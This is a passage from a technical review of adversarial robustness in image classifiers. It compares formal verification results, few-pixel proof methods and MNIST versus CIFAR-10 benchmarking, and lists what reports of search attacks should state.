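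| Dataset | L-infinity budget | Clean accuracy | Proven robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.38% | 93.32% | 0.64% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

The developers trained these networks to make proofs easier, which lowers their accuracy. RobustBench's best CIFAR-10 model has much higher clean accuracy, and its accuracy under attack at 8/255 is about twice the accuracy proven in the table. Some of that gap may come from adversarial examples that attacks have missed, but some also comes from the difference between the networks.

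For full-size ImageNet pictures, the competition had 18 tests on VGG-16, a network with 138 million parameters. They ranged from changes to one pixel to changes to all 150,528 values. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 safe, and three other tools proved 15 or 16. The benchmark's designer picked the pixels at random in advance. A proof for one pixel doesn't cover the others, and a one-pixel attacker can choose any of them. Each proof would cover all of one pixel's possible colours, so ruling out every one-pixel attack on a photograph could take 50,176 proofs, one per pixel, compared with 1,024 for a CIFAR-10 picture.

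Another benchmark shows how verification can check failed attacks. It uses two small vision transformers and CIFAR-10 images on which projected gradient descent had failed at a budget of 1/255, even after 1,000 restarts. It also excludes images that were easy to verify. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the remaining 200 cases safe and left 77 undecided. A tool called ACT claimed to prove all 200, but it gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks, and this one can't easily expose false proofs because it has no known adversarial examples. A proof is only as reliable as the software that produced it, and even α,β-CROWN made one error in the competition, while NeuralSAT made 94.

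### Proofs against changes to any few pixels

When an attacker can choose which pixels to change, a verifier has to cover every possible combination. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) reduces the work by proving larger groups of pixels safe. For example, an attacker who may change two of four pixels has six pairs to choose from. The groups {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4} and {2, 3, 4} contain all six pairs, so three proofs are enough. The groups can't be too large, because a proof becomes harder as more pixels vary.

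*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach and tested it mainly on images where an earlier attack had found no adversarial example within the pixel limit. The next table counts each combination of network and image separately.

| Dataset | Pixels the attacker may change | Cases with no known adversarial example | Proven safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3 | 815 | 814 (99.9%) |
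| MNIST | 4 | 731 | 727 (99.5%) |
| MNIST | 5 | 637 | 575 (90.3%) |
| MNIST | 6 | 554 | 345 (62.3%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 5 | 4 (80%) |

When the attack failed at three pixels on MNIST, no adversarial example existed in at least 814 of 815 cases. The rates are lower at five and six pixels, but this doesn't show that the attack missed more adversarial examples, because the verifier ran out of time on the remaining cases. The CIFAR-10 result comes from one network and ten pictures, and Deng and colleagues tested no ImageNet network. For a single pixel on MNIST, an exhaustive search can determine whether an adversarial example exists, so no verifier is needed.

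### MNIST as a test bed

MNIST is useful because tests on it take little compute and researchers can often check a failed search. These tests can also quickly expose a weak defence. Taghanaki et al. reported a robust accuracy of 64.25% for their MNIST defence, but Square Attack alone reduced it to zero.

But success on MNIST is a poor guide to success on larger images. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training keeps 88.50% accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.3, but only 44.04% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, about a tenth of that budget. Nobody has shown that the method gives no protection. Part of its success on MNIST, however, comes from thresholding nearly binary pixels, which doesn't work on photographs.

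Croce and Hein tested six defences on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy ranged from 83% to 93% on MNIST and from 35% to 53% on CIFAR-10. The ranking also changed, with the defence by Wong et al. coming last on MNIST and third on CIFAR-10. MNIST is therefore better suited to checking whether an attack or verifier works than to choosing a defence for photographs.

### What a report of a search attack must state

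To make results at different image sizes comparable, a report has to state:

- The distance measure and the range of pixel values.
- The perturbation budget and the image size at which the attack applies it, so that readers can convert an L-infinity budget into an L2 length.
- The number of pixels the attack may change and their share of the image.
- The query limit and the success rate at that limit, not only the average number of queries in successful attacks.
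- Whether the attack is targeted or untargeted, and, if targeted, how the attacker chose the targets and from how many classes.
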